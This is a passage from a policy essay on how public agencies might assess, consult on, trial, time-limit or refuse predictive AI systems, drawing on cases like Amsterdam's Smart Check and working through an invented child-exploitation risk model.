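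Stopping also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the cancellation as "a bit like no decision".

### Proposals that allow for a "no"

Anna Kawakami and colleagues developed *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) with staff from four American public agencies and three community groups, for use before an AI system is built. Agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and advocates discuss the proposed system's goal, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data, and whether the agency can run it properly. The discussion is meant to inform the decision whether to go ahead at all, and dropping the idea is a normal outcome. However, using the guidebook is voluntary, and the agency still makes the final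 decision.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They raise seven objections:

- a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision
- the data rarely measure what the agency really cares about
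- the people in the training data differ from those the agency will score
- people's lives are hard to predict by any method
- technical adjustments cannot remove unequal performance between groups
- the people affected can seldom contest the result
- people change their behaviour once they know what counts

"Against Predictive Optimization" examined eight real systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven critiques applied to every one. The paper concludes that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to show that it is.

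The argument is strongest when a prediction leads to a penalty. Most of the seven objections would also count against a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, but few patients would want a hospital to reject a good model for those reasons. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a model than as grounds for rejecting it.

A validity review examines the second objection more closely. Reviewers check whether the recorded quantity can stand in for the real one, and end the project if it cannot. The review costs little and needs no trial. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud score after journalists showed that it was biased against migrants and mothers, among others. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have found this bias before using the model by examining its categories and their origins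 in Dutch welfare history. That argument is easier to make in hindsight, but Robodebt's averaging would have quickly failed such a review.

None of this shows whether people will accept a system that works, and officials are poorly placed to guess. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human decision after a wait of, for example, eight weeks and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrong refusal. People on benefits were more reluctant to choose the AI than others were. Those not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when they were paid for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised their trust only slightly. Although the choices were hypothetical, the results are a good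 reason to ask recipients directly, and to doubt that adding an appeal will win over people who object to the system itself.

Consulting people is not enough if the agency can ignore their answer, as Amsterdam did. A stronger form of consultation gives a body outside the agency the power to refuse a system. Some American cities already have a version of this. In Oakland, a privacy commission with members from the public reviews surveillance technology, and police then need the city council's approval before they acquire it. A panel of the people whom a system would score could have the same power.

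Staged trials deal with uncertainty about results. The agency first runs the model on old records without acting on its output, then tries it on a small group, and expands only if it meets limits set in advance. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, set its acceptable margin before it began. Setting the limit early matters because a team that has spent years on a model will usually find a reason to give it more time.

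Under an expiry rule, permission to use an AI system would end after, say, three years unless the agency obtained it again. Canada requires scheduled reviews, but a late review does not stop a system from being used. Australia already applies an expiry rule to most of its regulations, repealing them automatically after about ten years unless the government renews them. California's prisons have used COMPAS for at least a decade without having to justify its use again.

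### Assessing an invented child-risk model

Suppose a council is responsible for 100,000 children, of whom 500 are victims of criminal or sexual exploitation. A vendor offers a model that combines school, housing, health and police records into a risk score. The council plans to send a social worker to the homes of the 1,000 children with the highest scores. It will store the scores in a database that it shares with the police.

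| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The precision is 10%. A flagged child is 20 times as likely to be a victim as a child picked at random, so the score is informative, though it misses four victims in five.

The model learns from children whom officials have already identified as victims, who may not be typical of all victims. Bristol's scores became useless after the police rebuilt the model using only their own records. Reviewers could ask schools, hospitals and charities for 50 confirmed cases that were not used to build the model. About ten of these should be among the 1,000 children with the highest scores. If only two are, or if all ten were already known to the police, the model is identifying children by their contact with the police, and the project should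 end.

Checking the 400 missed children is much harder, because the council would have to investigate nearly 250 unflagged families to find one victim, so the figure of 500 is an estimate that nobody can fully verify. If the model finds ten of the 50, the answer is yes, provided staff never treat a low score as a reason to drop a teacher's concern.

**Benefit.** If a visit and its follow-up take ten hours, 1,000 visits take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for six social workers. Suppose 60 of the 100 victims already have a social worker, as most of the highest-scoring children in Bristol did. The visits then find 40 victims whom nobody was helping. The same hours would cover 1,000 children on the council's waiting list of concerns raised by teachers and nurses. If 5% of those children are victims, staff would find 50, and the council should not buy the model. If 2% are, staff would find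 20, and the model is the better use of their time.

Suppose it is 2%. Whether rescuing 40 children justifies 900 wrong visits is a moral question, and many people would say it does. These figures alone are not enough to reject the model.

The council cannot ask each family for consent, because some of the exploiters are relatives. It can instead ask a panel of parents and young people, including some past victims, and agree to be bound by their vote. Suppose the panel, like the residents consulted in Bristol, does not want the data used against families, and votes yes only if the police cannot see the scores. The council cannot meet this condition, because the police share the database and may have to act on what they find there. The panel's answer to the plan as proposed is therefore no.

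Even a better model, with a precision of 20%, would find 200 victims and wrongly flag 800 children, and the police could still look up all 1,000.

Suppose the council moves the scores to a separate database that the police cannot open, and the panel agrees. A family still cannot appeal against a score it doesn't know about, and telling the family might warn an abuser. Even a family that knew would struggle to appeal, because nobody can prove that a child is not being exploited. The council could delete each flag after three months unless a social worker had found other evidence, and have an independent reviewer check a sample. That would spare the 900 a permanent mark on their records, but they still could not give their side before an investigation began. An investigation can end with a child taken into care, so the answer to compulsory visits is also no.

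A narrower plan might pass. A school nurse could offer help to the families of flagged children, and any family could decline without anyone recording it. The offers would take perhaps 2,000 hours. If the families of half the 40 unknown victims accepted, the council would help 20 children, compared with about four if it spent those hours on the waiting list.

The council should fix a stopping rule before the first offer. It could follow the first 300 flagged children for a year and stop if services confirm fewer than 20 as victims. A model with a true precision of 10% would fall below that line about 2% of the time, and one with a precision of 5% nearly 90% of the time. Both figures assume that every case is confirmed within the year. Some will not be, so the rule errs towards stopping. The council should also stop if the panel withdraws its agreement, if the police gain access, or if anyone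 changes the data that feed the model. Permission would lapse after two years in any case.

The council could enter most of these facts in Canada's questionnaire, which would turn them into a score and a list of duties. The council could then go ahead with the compulsory visits.

### Cost and capture

These assessments take time, and people wait while they are carried out. Canadian guidance suggests allowing one to three months for an expert review alone. A panel, a validity review and a staged trial might add a year, which would be excessive for a tool that sorts office mail but more reasonable for a model whose flags can lead to an investigator visiting someone's home. The effort should therefore depend on what happens to a person after a flag, which is the aim of Canada's impact levels.

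Heavier duties also give agencies more reason to argue that a tool falls outside them. Canada's immigration department uses a program called Chinook that summarises visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained that the refusals became generic. According to Das and colleagues' visa study, the department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI. Agencies would find it harder to avoid these duties if the duties depended on the kind of decision being made rather than the technology used.

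The organization that wants a system usually also runs its assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a department chooses its own reviewers, may publish a summary instead of their full report, and can reject their recommendations if it explains why. The guide has sensible rules on conflicts of interest and recommends reviewers from outside the department, but a reviewer who hopes for more work still has a reason to soften criticism. Having another body choose and pay the reviewers would reduce that incentive. Oversight may also never take place, as at Avon and Somerset Police, whose ethics group never met.

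A panel with a veto can also be captured, since somebody has to appoint it, and it may represent only part of the group. Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 members, in a city with about 35,000 people on welfare. De Koning thinks the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too afraid of another scandal. The surveys in Britain and the United States suggest that the council's distrust was not unusual among people on benefits, but a random sample of Amsterdam's recipients would have been better evidence than either the council's view or those surveys.

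### Politics and wrong refusals

Acceptance can also change for reasons that have little to do with the system. No assessment in 2018 could have predicted that the murder of George Floyd in 2020 would change what American city councils would tolerate from their police. Smart Check began in 2019, two years before the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government. An assessment can't forecast whether people will accept a system later, but it can establish whether they accept it now, which most agencies don't know. Giving the assessment an expiry date requires the agency to check again.

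The most serious objection is that refusals also do harm. In the invented council, compulsory visits would have reached 40 victims whom nobody was helping, while voluntary offers reach 20. Respecting the panel and the families leaves about 20 exploited children without help, and a person could reasonably find that unacceptable. These children are also much harder to see than the 900 families, because nobody sues over a model that a council never used, and no journalist can interview the child it would have found.

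Agencies can limit this damage by revisiting a refusal when the evidence changes, and by assessing the existing method in the same way as its proposed replacement. Amsterdam discovered that its caseworkers were biased only because it had to compare them with a model. After it cancelled Smart Check, the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed that report several times.
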